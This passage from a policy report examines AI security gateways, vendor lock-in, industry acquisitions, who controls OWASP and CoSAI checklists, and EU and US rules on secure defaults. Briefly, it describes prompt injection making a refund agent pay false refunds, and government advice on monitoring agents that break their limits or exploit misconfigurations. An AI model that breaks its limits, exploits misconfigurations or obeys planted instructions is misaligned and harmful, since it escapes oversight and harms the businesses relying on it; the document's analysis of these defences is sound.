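Switching costs also weaken the penalty for poor security. In the earlier example, a weak default cost the shop $500 a year on average. If the shop couldn't fix the weakness itself, it would need 60 years to earn back the $30,000 cost of switching, so it would stay even if it fully understood the risk. The vendor would therefore not lose the $2,000 that might have persuaded it to change the default. New customers don't face this switching cost, and a vendor with a bad reputation could lose many of them in a market growing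 as fast as AI security.

A gateway makes a customer less dependent on its model provider but more dependent on the gateway vendor. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing and Governing AI Agents At Scale Through A Unified AI Gateway* (2026) promises access to more than 3,000 models, tool servers and agents, with three lines of code to install. The customer can then leave a model provider by changing a name in its requests. F5, which sells products that manage and protect application traffic, quotes advice from Gartner that companies should stay independent of any single model or hosting provider. That is good advice, but a company can follow it fully and still depend on one gateway.

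The shop can delete the three lines as easily as it added them. But it accumulates rules, logs and identities over time, so leaving is easy in the first month and gets harder with every agent it adds.

Some of these ties also protect customers. Since October 22, 2026, customers of Palo Alto Networks' agent gateway have been able to use Idira, the company's identity product, to give each agent its own identity, permissions and audit trail. That is much safer than a shared key. But a customer who leaves the gateway may also have to replace its agents' identities.

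Anderson described a similar case from 2001. Microsoft's Passport let people log in to many websites with one password, which was convenient and arguably safer than dozens of weak ones. But it used Microsoft's own variant of a login protocol, so participating sites had to run Microsoft's server software. Microsoft had supposedly fixed this by the time Anderson wrote, but sites still couldn't use their own login servers.

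### Security suites absorb the specialists

Since 2025, large security companies have bought several makers of guardrails and gateways. The dates below come from the buyers' announcements, except for CalypsoAI's completion date, which comes from Agent Security Index.

| Company | What it made | Buyer | Agreement announced | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Model scanning, attack testing and filters | Palo Alto Networks | April 28, 2025 | July 22, 2025 |
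| CalypsoAI | Guardrails and attack testing | F5 | September 11, 2025 | September 29, 2025 |
| Lakera | Guardrails and attack testing | Check Point | September 16, 2025 | Expected in the fourth quarter of 2025 |
| Portkey | Gateway | Palo Alto Networks | Before completion | May 29, 2026 |

F5 agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI and expected the deal to have no material effect on its revenue. So it was probably paying more for the technology, and for what it could sell to its own customers, than for CalypsoAI's existing customers.

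The acquiring companies say openly that they want to set the standard. When Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced the Protect AI deal in April, it described a product that would secure AI "end to end". When the deal closed in July, Palo Alto Networks (2025) called itself "the definitive standard for comprehensive AI security". It hopes its gateway will become the "industry blueprint", and Check Point's chief executive spoke of "setting the benchmark". These are marketing phrases, but Palo Alto Networks can supply its defaults to more than 70,000 customers and Check Point to more than 100,000.

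Few independent makers are left in some parts of the market. On November 20, 2026, Agent Security Index listed 28 of its 102 tools as acquired or owned by a parent company. That count understates the position of large companies because it leaves out products they built themselves. Of the 17 guardrail products in the index, six are listed as acquired or owned by a parent company, and eight more come from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA. That leaves three, including Vigil, whose code was last updated in January 2024.

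There are good reasons to buy a suite. When Palo Alto Networks (2026) announced that it had completed the Portkey deal, it argued that customers without a suite have to assemble a "patchwork" of separate products or wait for older platforms to catch up. Gaps between separate products can be dangerous, and a company with two security engineers can't maintain the connections among six products. Anderson gave a less flattering reason: managers often buy mediocre products from famous suppliers because nobody gets fired for it.

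Opet's letter raises the opposite worry, that when many companies depend on a few providers, a breach at one spreads to all its customers. Companies used to run software in their own separate environments, which limited how far an attack could reach.

A buyer can also stop maintaining a product it acquires. Protect AI had made LLM Guard, a free, open-source set of more than 35 filters. According to Ben of Grepture, a company that sells a replacement, it had become the default choice for developers who wanted to add guardrails. Development slowed after Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, and the maintainers archived the project on July 9, 2026. They no longer update the filters, which become less effective as attackers find new tricks.

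Harvey (2026), a company that makes AI for lawyers, announced in September that it had bought Guardrails AI, which made another open-source set of filters. The free filters may remain available, but Harvey has moved the team that made them to its own products.

### Ways to make leaving easier

Open-source software gives customers some protection. A commercial gateway stops working if its owner closes it, but customers can keep running an open-source gateway such as agentgateway even if its maintainers lose interest, and someone else can take over the code. A package on PyPI already continues LLM Guard this way, with security patches and bug fixes, so users can probably keep most of their rules.

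But they have to trust new maintainers with a program that reads every message. The attacks on LiteLLM showed what a malicious package can do from that position. Even with an open licence, a shop that moves to a different product must still pay to train its staff and satisfy its auditors.

Shared log formats also make it easier to switch vendors. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, has common names for details such as which model an agent called and how many tokens it used. If the shop's gateway records events in this format, another vendor's tools can read them. This makes it easier to keep using old records and reports, but it doesn't translate the shop's rules.

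Customers can also avoid buying everything from one supplier. Palo Alto Networks describes how to connect its commercial filter to NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit. A customer with this setup could replace the filter and keep the toolkit, or try two filters on the same messages before choosing. It would still have to test the new filter's thresholds, and someone would have to maintain the connection.

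AI agents may lower the cost of switching more than any of these. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) argues that companies have kept customers partly by making it expensive to connect their systems to anyone else's. Agents can translate data between formats and write the code that does it. They can also operate a web page as a person would, so a vendor can't keep data in just by refusing to offer an export function. The paper cites a test of web tasks on which agents scored about 9% in 2023 and 72% in January 2026, compared with 78% for people.

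The argument applies well to gateways. An agent could read the shop's rules on the old gateway's control panel, rewrite them for the new one and set up the new connections. If it did 80% of the $21,000 of work on rules, logs and identity links in the table, the shop would save $16,800, cutting the cost of leaving from $30,000 to $13,200. Most of the remaining cost would be for staff training and audit evidence, which depend on people being satisfied with the new product.

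Mistakes are the main danger. Marro and Torr warn that agents can invent links between fields or leave out important ones, silently corrupting data. A missing security rule is especially hard to notice because every legitimate refund still goes through. The shop could replay a month of old requests through both gateways and compare the decisions. It would also need to try some attacks, since the old requests might not include any.

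Marro and Torr also acknowledge that lock-in may move to the model and the agent framework. A company that relies on one vendor's agent to connect all its systems would find that agent hard to replace. Their proposed remedies include open-source frameworks and adapters that translate between agent protocols such as MCP.

### Has anyone left?

There is very little evidence on how often customers change gateways or guardrails. Plumb's survey shows that companies use several orchestration platforms at once, but it doesn't show that they drop any. Marro and Torr cite a study of another market, online networking, that linked lower switching costs to higher customer turnover, but they note that other researchers doubt whether the pattern is general.

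LLM Guard is the nearest thing to a test of whether customers can leave, but its users had to either move or keep an abandoned product. Their choices can't show how many would have left a working product because a rival was safer. PyPI's download figures could at least show how quickly users moved to the maintained copy, although automated downloads would make those figures less accurate.

LiteLLM would make a better test. Attackers put malware into it twice in seven months, rival gateways were available, and because it used OpenAI's request format, switching took fairly little reprogramming. If few customers left despite this, reputation is a weak check on gateway vendors. LiteLLM could count the departures from its own records, but nobody appears to have published a figure.

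Datadog's figures give some reason to expect that most customers stayed with their vendors. Few AWS customers enforced the safer credential service in its first three years, although that change was free and didn't require switching vendors.

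## Who writes the industry's shared checklists and protocols?

A customer who can't easily leave a vendor may still be able to hold it to a protocol or risk checklist that its competitors also follow. But vendors' employees help write these documents, so it matters who pays for the work and who has the final vote.

### From one company's practice to a common document

A shared document often starts as one company's way of working. The company publishes it and then gives it to an organisation that its competitors can join. Engineers from those competitors propose changes, the organisation approves a version, and the competitors can follow it without endorsing a rival.

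Google published its Secure AI Framework in 2023. In *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*, Venables, writing as Google Cloud's security chief, described spending about a year organizing CoSAI. It launched in July 2024 with 14 founding sponsors, including Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic (CoSAI, 2024). In February 2026, Cisco, another founding sponsor, gave CoSAI its Project CodeGuard, a set of security rules for AI coding tools, according to CoSAI's *News & Blogs*. One of the two chairs of CoSAI's governing board works for Cisco and the other for Google.

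Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, about a year after releasing the protocol. The foundation is a fund within the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund, and Google, Microsoft and AWS were among its first paying members.

A donor gives up some control, but other companies then build around a design that already fits the donor's products. In Farrell and Simcoe's game, this benefit is the extra payoff D for the firm whose technology everyone adopts. Readers therefore have good reason to ask who donated the Agent Control Standard, but OWASP announced the donation without naming the donor.

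The table compares four organisations that publish shared documents on AI security.

| | OWASP GenAI Security Project | CoSAI | Cloud Security Alliance | Agentic AI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Steve Wilson started its first list in 2023 | Google brought it together in 2024 | Security practitioners founded it in 2009 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Block founded it in 2025 |
| Main AI security work | Top-ten lists, a list of data risks, a product directory | Shared-responsibility framework, list of threats to MCP | AI Controls Matrix | MCP |
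| Who decides on the text | Project leaders and the board | Mostly paying sponsors | Volunteer working groups and staff | MCP's maintainers |
| Can anyone check compliance? | No official scheme | No official scheme, but a scorecard is in development | Yes, through self-assessment and certification | Partly, by testing software against the protocol |

### Who pays, and who votes

Sponsors pay the OWASP GenAI Security Project between $7,500 and $35,000 a year, depending on their size and sponsorship level, according to the project's *Sponsorship Comittment*. In return, their logos appear in every document the project produces. Most of the sponsors named in the project's *Sponsors and Supporters* sell security, including Palo Alto Networks, Trend Micro and Snyk. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is an exception. The project's *Become A Sponsor* says that sponsorship doesn't affect governance.

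The project's rules are consistent with that promise, because no payment buys a vote. But companies can lend staff, which probably brings more influence than a logo. OWASP's parent foundation advertises this kind of influence. OWASP's *Partnership Opportunities* lists the chance to "Shape Industry Standards" by contributing to its projects as a benefit for corporate partners.

Anyone can propose a change to the project's documents, but only the board, the core team and the leaders of individual initiatives have binding votes. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Project Governance*, the sitting board and core team elect the board. The board appoints some of the core team, and the others join by leading an initiative that the board and core team have approved. Ordinary members therefore cannot vote the leadership out, and the board can change these rules on its own. Wilson, who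 sits on the board, is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company.

At CoSAI, sponsors do get votes. A premier sponsor pays $70,000 a year, and other companies pay between $2,600 and $31,500 depending on their size, according to CoSAI's *Join Us*. The *Open Project Rules* (2022) of OASIS, the standards body that hosts CoSAI, let each sponsor appoint one voting member of the governing board and the technical steering committee appoint one more. A company with eight employees could therefore get the same board vote as Google for $2,600.

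Sponsors have more power than outsiders on the steering committee. Each premier or founding sponsor may choose one member. Outsiders get at most one seat per workstream, or three in total under the rules that CoSAI (2024) updated in October 2025, while the founding sponsors alone could fill 14. Both the committee and the board must approve an official release, so outsiders can write much of a document but can't get it published without the sponsors' agreement.

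Volunteers in working groups draft the Cloud Security Alliance's controls, and the alliance invites public comments. A year's corporate membership with a support package costs $15,000, according to the alliance's *Industry Leadership*. The top tier of its *CSA AI Safety Ambassador Program* gives a company a seat on a leadership council and puts its logo in the alliance's AI research publications.

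MCP separates funding from editorial control more clearly. The foundation's board, where large paying members have seats, controls the budget. MCP's maintainers decide what goes into the protocol, and they take part as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. Anyone can propose a change, but a maintainer has to sponsor it, and the lead maintainers can veto it. But many maintainers work for companies that sell AI, so the separation is only partial.

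### What an auditor can check

OWASP's top ten lists dangers and suggested remedies but sets no pass mark, so an auditor can't certify that a company complies with it. A vendor can advertise that its product addresses the list without anyone checking the claim.

The Cloud Security Alliance also runs a registry where a company can publish its answers to a questionnaire based on the AI Controls Matrix. A higher level also requires certification against ISO/IEC 42001, the formal standard for managing AI. The alliance uses AI to score the questionnaires and includes free submissions in its membership package, so it takes money from some of the companies it assesses. Anderson criticised a similar arrangement in the Common Criteria scheme, but automated scoring gives companies less chance to shop around for a lenient examiner.

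MCP is the easiest of these documents to test, because a program can check whether a server rejects a token meant for another server. But this test applies only to servers that use MCP's optional authorisation rules.

### How "excessive agency" rose to third place

OWASP says an AI system has "excessive agency" when it has more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. The shop's refund agent has excessive agency if it can read 500 customers' addresses and email anyone. Excessive agency ranked eighth in OWASP's first list in 2023, sixth in the 2025 edition and third in 2026. OWASP credits the list to hundreds of experts collectively, so it is unclear who proposed this item.

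Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes. For 2026, the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, according to ReversingLabs. Software sorted the 6,639 records that had enough detail. The vote made up three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents one quarter, because the project's leaders didn't want one unusual year of data to override practitioners' judgement.

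That weighting leaves the voters largely in control. Suppose each risk gets a score from 0 to 100 from the vote and another from the incidents, and the ranking uses an average weighted 75% to the vote and 25% to the incidents. The incidents can then change the gap between two risks by at most 25 points. A risk that leads another by 34 points in the vote has a weighted lead of 0.75 × 34 = 25.5 points, so it stays ahead whatever the incident scores are.

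Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP ranked prompt injection first, even though it wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says few clean examples reach public databases because companies defend themselves so well against it. That may be true, but the same reasoning could justify a high rank for any risk that people fear and rarely see. Vendors' policies may also keep the count low. Google and Anthropic have declined to treat certain prompt injections as vulnerabilities, so attacks like those may never enter a vulnerability database.

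Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for agents and supports the project, called excessive agency the risk on which the vote and the incidents match most clearly.

Vendors quickly put the new ranking to use. OWASP published the list on August 3, and 11 days later *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) pointed to the rise of excessive agency and presented Akamai's firewall for AI. CrowdStrike's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* uses OWASP's risk names as headings. In *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?*, Trend Micro, one of the project's sponsors, gives advice and then pitches its own products.

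The idea had reached buyers much earlier. FS-ISAC, an industry group (not a regulator) through which financial companies share information about threats, included "Excessive Permissions/Agency" among the risks of generative AI in its guidance *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024). The wording probably came from OWASP's list, although FS-ISAC could have arrived at it separately.

### What the crosswalk connects

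Compliance teams can now find OWASP's risks through a crosswalk, a table that matches entries in one document with related entries in others. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), published on September 1, maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ISO and NIST standards and the EU AI Act. An earlier version covered 41 vulnerabilities and 20 frameworks, according to *GenAI Security Crosswalk* by Guilherme Junior, who created and leads the project. Ten of the 41 came from the list for language-model applications, ten from a similar list for agents, and 21 from a list of data security risks.

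Suppose a bank's compliance team wants to check a supplier's AI agent for "excessive agency", a risk listed by a volunteer project. The team can look up the risk, find the matching controls in the frameworks the bank already follows, and export them to its compliance software. The bank can then require the supplier to answer a question about that risk. Nobody seems to have counted how many buyers ask about it.

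A mapping shows only that somebody judged two items to be related. The earlier crosswalk linked the risks in the agent list to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight. That article applies only to systems the law classes as high-risk, and a refund agent probably isn't one. Even if it were, the mapping couldn't show that a person is overseeing it or would notice a false refund. The mapping also doesn't mean that the EU has approved OWASP's list.

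The earlier version's company scores need similar caution. A company could rate its own coverage by ticking boxes, and the tool labelled these ratings "unvalidated". The highest rating required evidence for at least 20 entries, so a company could earn it with no evidence for the other 21. The project does invite corrections, and GenAI Security Crosswalk's *Security Policy* treats a wrong legal citation as a security flaw that users should report. This is sensible because a wrong citation could lead a company to believe it had met a duty that it hadn't.

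Some people work on both the informal lists and the formal standards. Rob van der Veer founded the AI Exchange, another OWASP project, and works on two ISO standards and the European standards that support the AI Act. EU member states elected van der Veer co-editor of the European work, according to OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*. The organisations have also begun to coordinate. In May 2026, CoSAI, the Cloud Security Alliance, both OWASP projects and NIST became charter members of a group called MOSAIC, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026). This could reduce contradictions between their documents, but it could also spread a mistake or bias from one document to the others more quickly.

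### Do the lists favour what vendors can sell?

The suspicion that vendors have captured these documents rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. Vendors supply much of the money and staff.
2. Their employees favour risks that their products address.
3. Those employees have enough influence to raise such risks in the lists.
4. The lists therefore lean towards problems that vendors can sell protection against.

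The sponsors' fees support the claim about money, but the claim about staff is harder to check. The more than 30,000 members of OWASP's project are people who joined its LinkedIn group, and far fewer will have drafted anything. CoSAI's voting rules give vendors enough influence to shape its documents. At OWASP, vendors' influence depends on which of their employees lead the work and how many of them vote.

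The 2026 ranking is the best available evidence on whether voters favour what vendors sell. Voters ranked prompt injection first although few incidents supported that position, and ranked misinformation low although it appeared often in the incident data. This fits the capture argument, because many companies sell filters for prompt injection, while confidently wrong answers are harder to turn into a security product.

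It also fits an innocent explanation. The voters are mostly security practitioners, who are used to looking for attackers, and a wrong answer often has no attacker behind it. OWASP could help settle the question by publishing the votes broken down by type of employer. If employees of filter companies ranked prompt injection much higher than security staff at banks and shops did, commercial bias would be the more likely explanation.

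Defenders of the lists can point to risks that no product solves, such as prompt injection, which Wilson compared to death and taxes in an interview with ReversingLabs. But a risk that nobody can eliminate may be very profitable for vendors, because customers keep paying for protection.

Advice that costs customers almost nothing is better evidence against vendor capture. For excessive agency, OWASP recommends giving an agent fewer tools, with narrower functions and permissions. A shop whose agent has an unrestricted email tool can follow this advice by deleting the tool. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI Data Security Initiative* describes a list that labels protections by whether a company should buy them, build them or do both. Counting those labels would give a rough measure of how far the list favours purchases.

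The project's main advice in 2026 is to assume that an attacker will eventually fool the model and to limit the damage. That is awkward for companies that sell filters, but it suits companies like FusionAuth, which sells login and access software. FusionAuth's Dave Hayes told ReversingLabs that a developer should spend less on protecting the model's inputs and more on limiting what the model can reach. Vendors with different products will sometimes want different things from a list, which makes it harder for any one of them to control it.

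They still share an interest in selling something. Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, agreed with the advice in principle but feared that companies would respond by adding another approval step or policy engine. Maccherone would rather have systems that detect failures quickly and learn from them, and would give AI systems more agency to repair themselves. Giving more agency to an agent that pays refunds could be dangerous, but the warning about controls is reasonable, because a company that buys a control for every listed risk may have little left to spend on recovering from an attack.

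The evidence therefore supports a mild version of the capture argument. Vendors probably influence which risks get attention, but they haven't kept cheap, effective remedies out of the lists.

### Can outsiders contest a draft?

Practitioners have a good claim to write these documents because they often see problems before regulators do. Jason Rebholz, whose company Evoke Security sponsors the OWASP project, recalled that the project's research was one of the few resources available when Rebholz began working on agent security. The early lists were partly predictions, though. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the first list came out. Incident data later supported the prediction about excessive agency.

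Open drafting also gives critics a chance to object. The proposal for CoSAI's responsibility framework, *Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, included a list of its drawbacks, the question of whether it was "too opinionated" and a request for help from customers and experts on regulation. CoSAI's rules call for at least seven working days for comments on major changes. In the OWASP project, a proposal can pass if nobody objects within 72 hours, so someone who is away for a few days could miss it. OWASP's licence lets anyone publish a corrected copy of its documents, but the copy would lack the name that makes buyers trust the original.

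Small customers have little reason to take part even when they are welcome. Suppose a better document would save each of 10,000 shops $50 a year, or $500,000 in total. A shop with eight employees would pay CoSAI $2,600 for a vote and might spend 100 hours on the work at $60 an hour. It would spend $8,600 to save $50 a year, so no shop would join. A vendor that expects the document to bring in $20,000 of extra profit would join, even if the 10,000 shops would be better off with a different text.

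Some large buyers take part, including PayPal, which was a founding premier sponsor of CoSAI. A trade association could represent many shops for $1,300 a year, plus somebody's time. CoSAI's board reviews the rules for steering committee seats annually, so it could reserve some seats for companies that use AI but don't sell AI or tools to secure it.

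## What have regulators required so far?

Small customers have little say in the committees that write shared checklists, but a law can change a default for all of them at once. Vendors' influence is often explained by their moving faster than regulators. That explanation fits detailed security rules for AI, which barely existed by December 2026, better than it fits defaults. In October 2024, a month before Anthropic released MCP, the European Union adopted a law requiring products to ship with secure settings. But most of that law applies only from December 2027, and it seems to leave out many hosted AI services.

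### The AI Act's late standards

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or judge whether a person should get credit. The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity throughout their life. The text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for measures, where appropriate, against tampering with training data, attacks on confidentiality and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Planted instructions probably count as such inputs, although the article doesn't name prompt injection.

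Engineers can't build to a word like "appropriate", so the Act relies on harmonised standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests these from recognised European standards bodies and lists them in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities presume it has met the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may comply in some other way, but then it has to prove that it meets the requirements. For example, if a standard called for a fixed check on every tool call that moves money, a company with such a check could cite the standard. Without a standard, it would have to persuade the authorities that its own choice, which may be its framework's default, was appropriate.

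The standards are very late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that in May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, which appeared in October 2026, covers quality management (how a company organises and checks its own work), so it is unlikely to settle whether an agent framework should check tool calls. The others were still in development.

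The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards were missing. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect in July 2026, moved the duties for uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as toys, moved to August 2, 2028. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission had wanted to tie the delay to the readiness of the standards, but the final law has fixed dates. The duties will therefore begin even if most of the standards are still missing. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only bought time.

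The table sets the European record beside what the industry did in the same years.

| Year | European law | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Commission requests AI standards | OWASP publishes its first top ten for language models |
| 2024 | EU publishes the AI Act and adopts the Cyber Resilience Act | CoSAI launches; Anthropic releases MCP |
| 2025 | Standards bodies miss two deadlines | MCP's maintainers revise it three times |
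| 2026 | EU postpones high-risk duties; first harmonised AI standard appears | MCP's maintainers revise it again; OWASP updates its top ten |

The Commission asked for standards before most companies had deployed an agent. While it waited for the first one, Anthropic released a protocol, and the protocol's maintainers revised it four times.

Model providers have no harmonised standard to follow either. As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested one for general-purpose models and instead pointed companies to a code of practice. The Parliament's researchers note that following the code doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

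### When a deployer takes on a provider's duties

Under the AI Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A company that builds its own agent from a framework and a rented model is therefore probably the provider of that agent, though not of the model. A company that buys a finished agent is a deployer and has lighter duties.

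Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the shop buys a refund agent and later has it decide which customers may pay in instalments. That could count as judging people's creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use. If so, the shop would be responsible for the cybersecurity of a system whose framework, gateway and guardrails other companies wrote.

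Under the Act, a company that supplies tools or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on what information and technical access it will give. But the Act exempts suppliers that publish their tools under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are all open source, so the shop might have only their public documentation.

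### A law about default settings

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network, whether or not they use AI. Annex I requires manufacturers to supply these products "with a secure by default configuration" and to let users reset them to their original state. Products must also have protection against unauthorised access, such as a login, and a design that gives attackers few ways in.

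The Act leaves manufacturers to decide which settings count as secure, based on their own risk assessments. A manufacturer may conclude that a requirement doesn't apply to its product if it documents why. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises guidance from the Commission that limits this freedom. Under the guidance, manufacturers must judge risks against the level of security the law requires, not against their own appetite for risk, commercial strategy or costs. The guidance isn't binding, but a vendor that left a login off to win more developers would struggle to justify that under it.

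The one exception to the secure-default rule is that a manufacturer and a business customer can agree on different settings for a tailor-made product. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), prepared by its staff, interpret this narrowly. Software built for one customer's closed network could qualify, but a platform that many businesses customise with plug-ins does not. An agent framework sold to thousands of developers is therefore unlikely to qualify, even if each developer customises it heavily.

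The FAQs also explain how the rule applies to components. The maker of an encryption library might have to ship it with outdated methods turned off, but isn't responsible if another company turns them back on in its own product. By the same reasoning, a framework's maker would be responsible for the settings it ships, and the developer for any it loosens. Framework makers who argue that they can't know each customer's needs could still offer loose settings, as long as customers had to choose them.

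A manufacturer that breaks the essential requirements can face a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Which AI tools does it cover?

Regulators' requirements so far depend mainly on where the software runs and how its maker earns money. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the Commission's guidance, finalised in July 2026, covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems. It covers remotely accessed software only if an installed product needs that software to work.

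The EU Cyber Resilience Act applies in full to open-source software only if its maker supplies it commercially. Charging for the software counts as commercial supply, and using free software to earn money from other products or services can too. Offering optional paid support separately doesn't count. Organisations that sustain open-source projects meant for commercial use, without selling them, are "stewards", which have lighter duties and don't face fines under the Act. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?* describes those duties as mainly having a security policy and cooperating with the authorities.

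The table applies these rules to products that AI deployers use. Its answers are interpretations, because no court has ruled on such a case and the Commission has left the Act's overlap with the AI Act for possible later guidance.

| AI tool | Does the secure-default rule apply? | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway or guardrail that a company sells and customers install | Probably | Whether it needs an outside assessment |
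| Free open-source edition of a product that a company also sells | Probably not, but the company has a steward's duties | Whether the free edition earns money in some other way |
| Free framework whose maker sells a related service | Possibly | How closely the free and paid products must be linked |
| Project hosted by a non-profit foundation, such as agentgateway | Probably not | Which supporters count as stewards |
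| Hosted service, such as Bedrock Guardrails or Azure Foundry | Probably not | Whether an installed product depends on it |

The largest gap is in hosted services. The secure-default rule probably doesn't cover the long-lived keys that Azure Foundry turns on by default, because customers use Foundry remotely. Another EU law, NIS2, requires medium-sized and large cloud companies to manage their security risks, but it doesn't require each product to have secure defaults.

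Free editions are another gap. LiteLLM offers both a free and a paid enterprise edition of its gateway. If the law treats the free edition as a separate, non-commercial version, LiteLLM could again give unknown callers administrator powers by default without breaking the secure-default rule.

A company that builds free software into a paid product must meet the full rules for the whole product and check the components it uses. Red Hat, which sells a platform that includes Ray, would therefore have a legal reason to keep the network controls it already adds around Ray. People who download Ray themselves might not get this protection, depending on whether the law treats Ray as commercial.

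If Ray did count as commercial, its lack of a login would have been hard to defend, because the risk assessment has to consider reasonably foreseeable use as well as intended use. Anyscale intended Ray for closed networks, but after 2023 it knew that some users were putting it on the open internet.

The Act could also apply to the shop, depending on whether its software is installed or hosted. A refund agent that runs only on a website is probably outside the Act. If the shop offers a phone app that needs the shop's own server software to handle refunds, the Act could cover that software as part of the app. It probably still wouldn't cover the model provider's separate service.

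Most covered products need only the manufacturer's own assessment, but some categories, including firewalls and intrusion prevention systems, need an outside one. A product's category depends on its main function, and authorities can look at its advertising to determine that function. A vendor that markets its guardrail as an "AI firewall" could therefore have to pay for an outside assessment.

### Old versions and new reports

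The secure-default rule applies from December 11, 2027. It covers products that reach the market from that date, and older products only if the maker substantially modifies them. A version of downloadable software reaches the market when its maker first supplies it commercially. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), the draft of the July guidance, gives examples in which later downloads and minor updates do not change that date.

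If a vendor first sells a gateway in November 2027 with login turned off by default, the secure-default rule would not cover that version even when a customer downloads it in 2029. New defaults already spread slowly, and this gives vendors a way to slow them further.

The duty to report attacks began earlier, on September 11, 2026, and also covers older products. Manufacturers must tell a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, about vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and about severe security incidents. The first warning is due within 24 hours.

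This duty could weaken vendors' control over what counts as a flaw. The Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness in a product that a cyber threat can exploit, with no exception for weaknesses the maker intended. A European authority could therefore treat an unsafe default in a covered product as a flaw even if the vendor considered it part of the design, as Anyscale did with Ray. The definition might also cover a prompt injection flaw in an installed AI application, but a researcher's demonstration alone wouldn't trigger a report, because reporting requires evidence of real attacks.

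### Voluntary rules in the United States

American agencies have mostly asked vendors to improve their defaults rather than requiring them to. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, began its secure-by-design campaign in April 2023. It urged software makers to replace "hardening guides", which explain how to tighten a product's settings, with "loosening guides", which explain the risks of relaxing secure default settings. In May 2024, 68 companies signed a CISA pledge to work towards seven goals within a year, such as fewer default passwords and wider use of multi-factor login. The pledge covered hosted services as well as installed software, so it was broader than the EU's secure-default rule, but it set no penalty for companies that fell short.

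NIST launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* in February 2026 to foster "industry-led technical standards and open protocols". NIST said it would produce voluntary guidelines, help remove barriers to protocols that let agents work together, and study how agents can prove their identity. It asked for comments on agent security by March 9 and on a paper about identity and authorisation by April 2. Identity and authorisation matter a good deal for defaults, since Dantuluri and Sundi found that frameworks let sub-agents inherit powers they don't need.

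The results so far are modest. NIST's November 2026 draft taxonomy of attacks on agents has similar aims, but it was still open for comment in early December and doesn't specify which settings a framework should ship with.

In October 2026 three agencies published more specific advice, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The NSA is the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government networks. The advice has ten voluntary practices in five stages:

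- **Prepare:** set up technical controls, and get staff ready to respond.
- **Detect:** monitor agents for unexpected activity, and protect the monitors themselves.
- **Respond:** keep and analyse evidence, and stop the unwanted activity.
- **Recover:** check and strengthen containment before restarting the agents.
- **Report:** coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

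The technical controls include giving agents only the access they need, limiting their network connections to an approved list and routing those connections through a monitored gateway. The agencies also tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often, so an unsafe default is a risk even if no outsider finds it, because the company's own agent might.

The advice is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say it may also apply to deployers. It focuses on what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent breaks its limits without anyone telling it to. Actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. So if a planted paragraph made the shop's agent pay false refunds, that would not be a control incident, though many of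 the same controls would help.

The October document uses "super intelligence" where earlier American documents used "artificial intelligence". This can mislead, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any person. NIST's AI centre has changed its name to match. It was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in February and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by October.

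### The British code and ETSI's baseline

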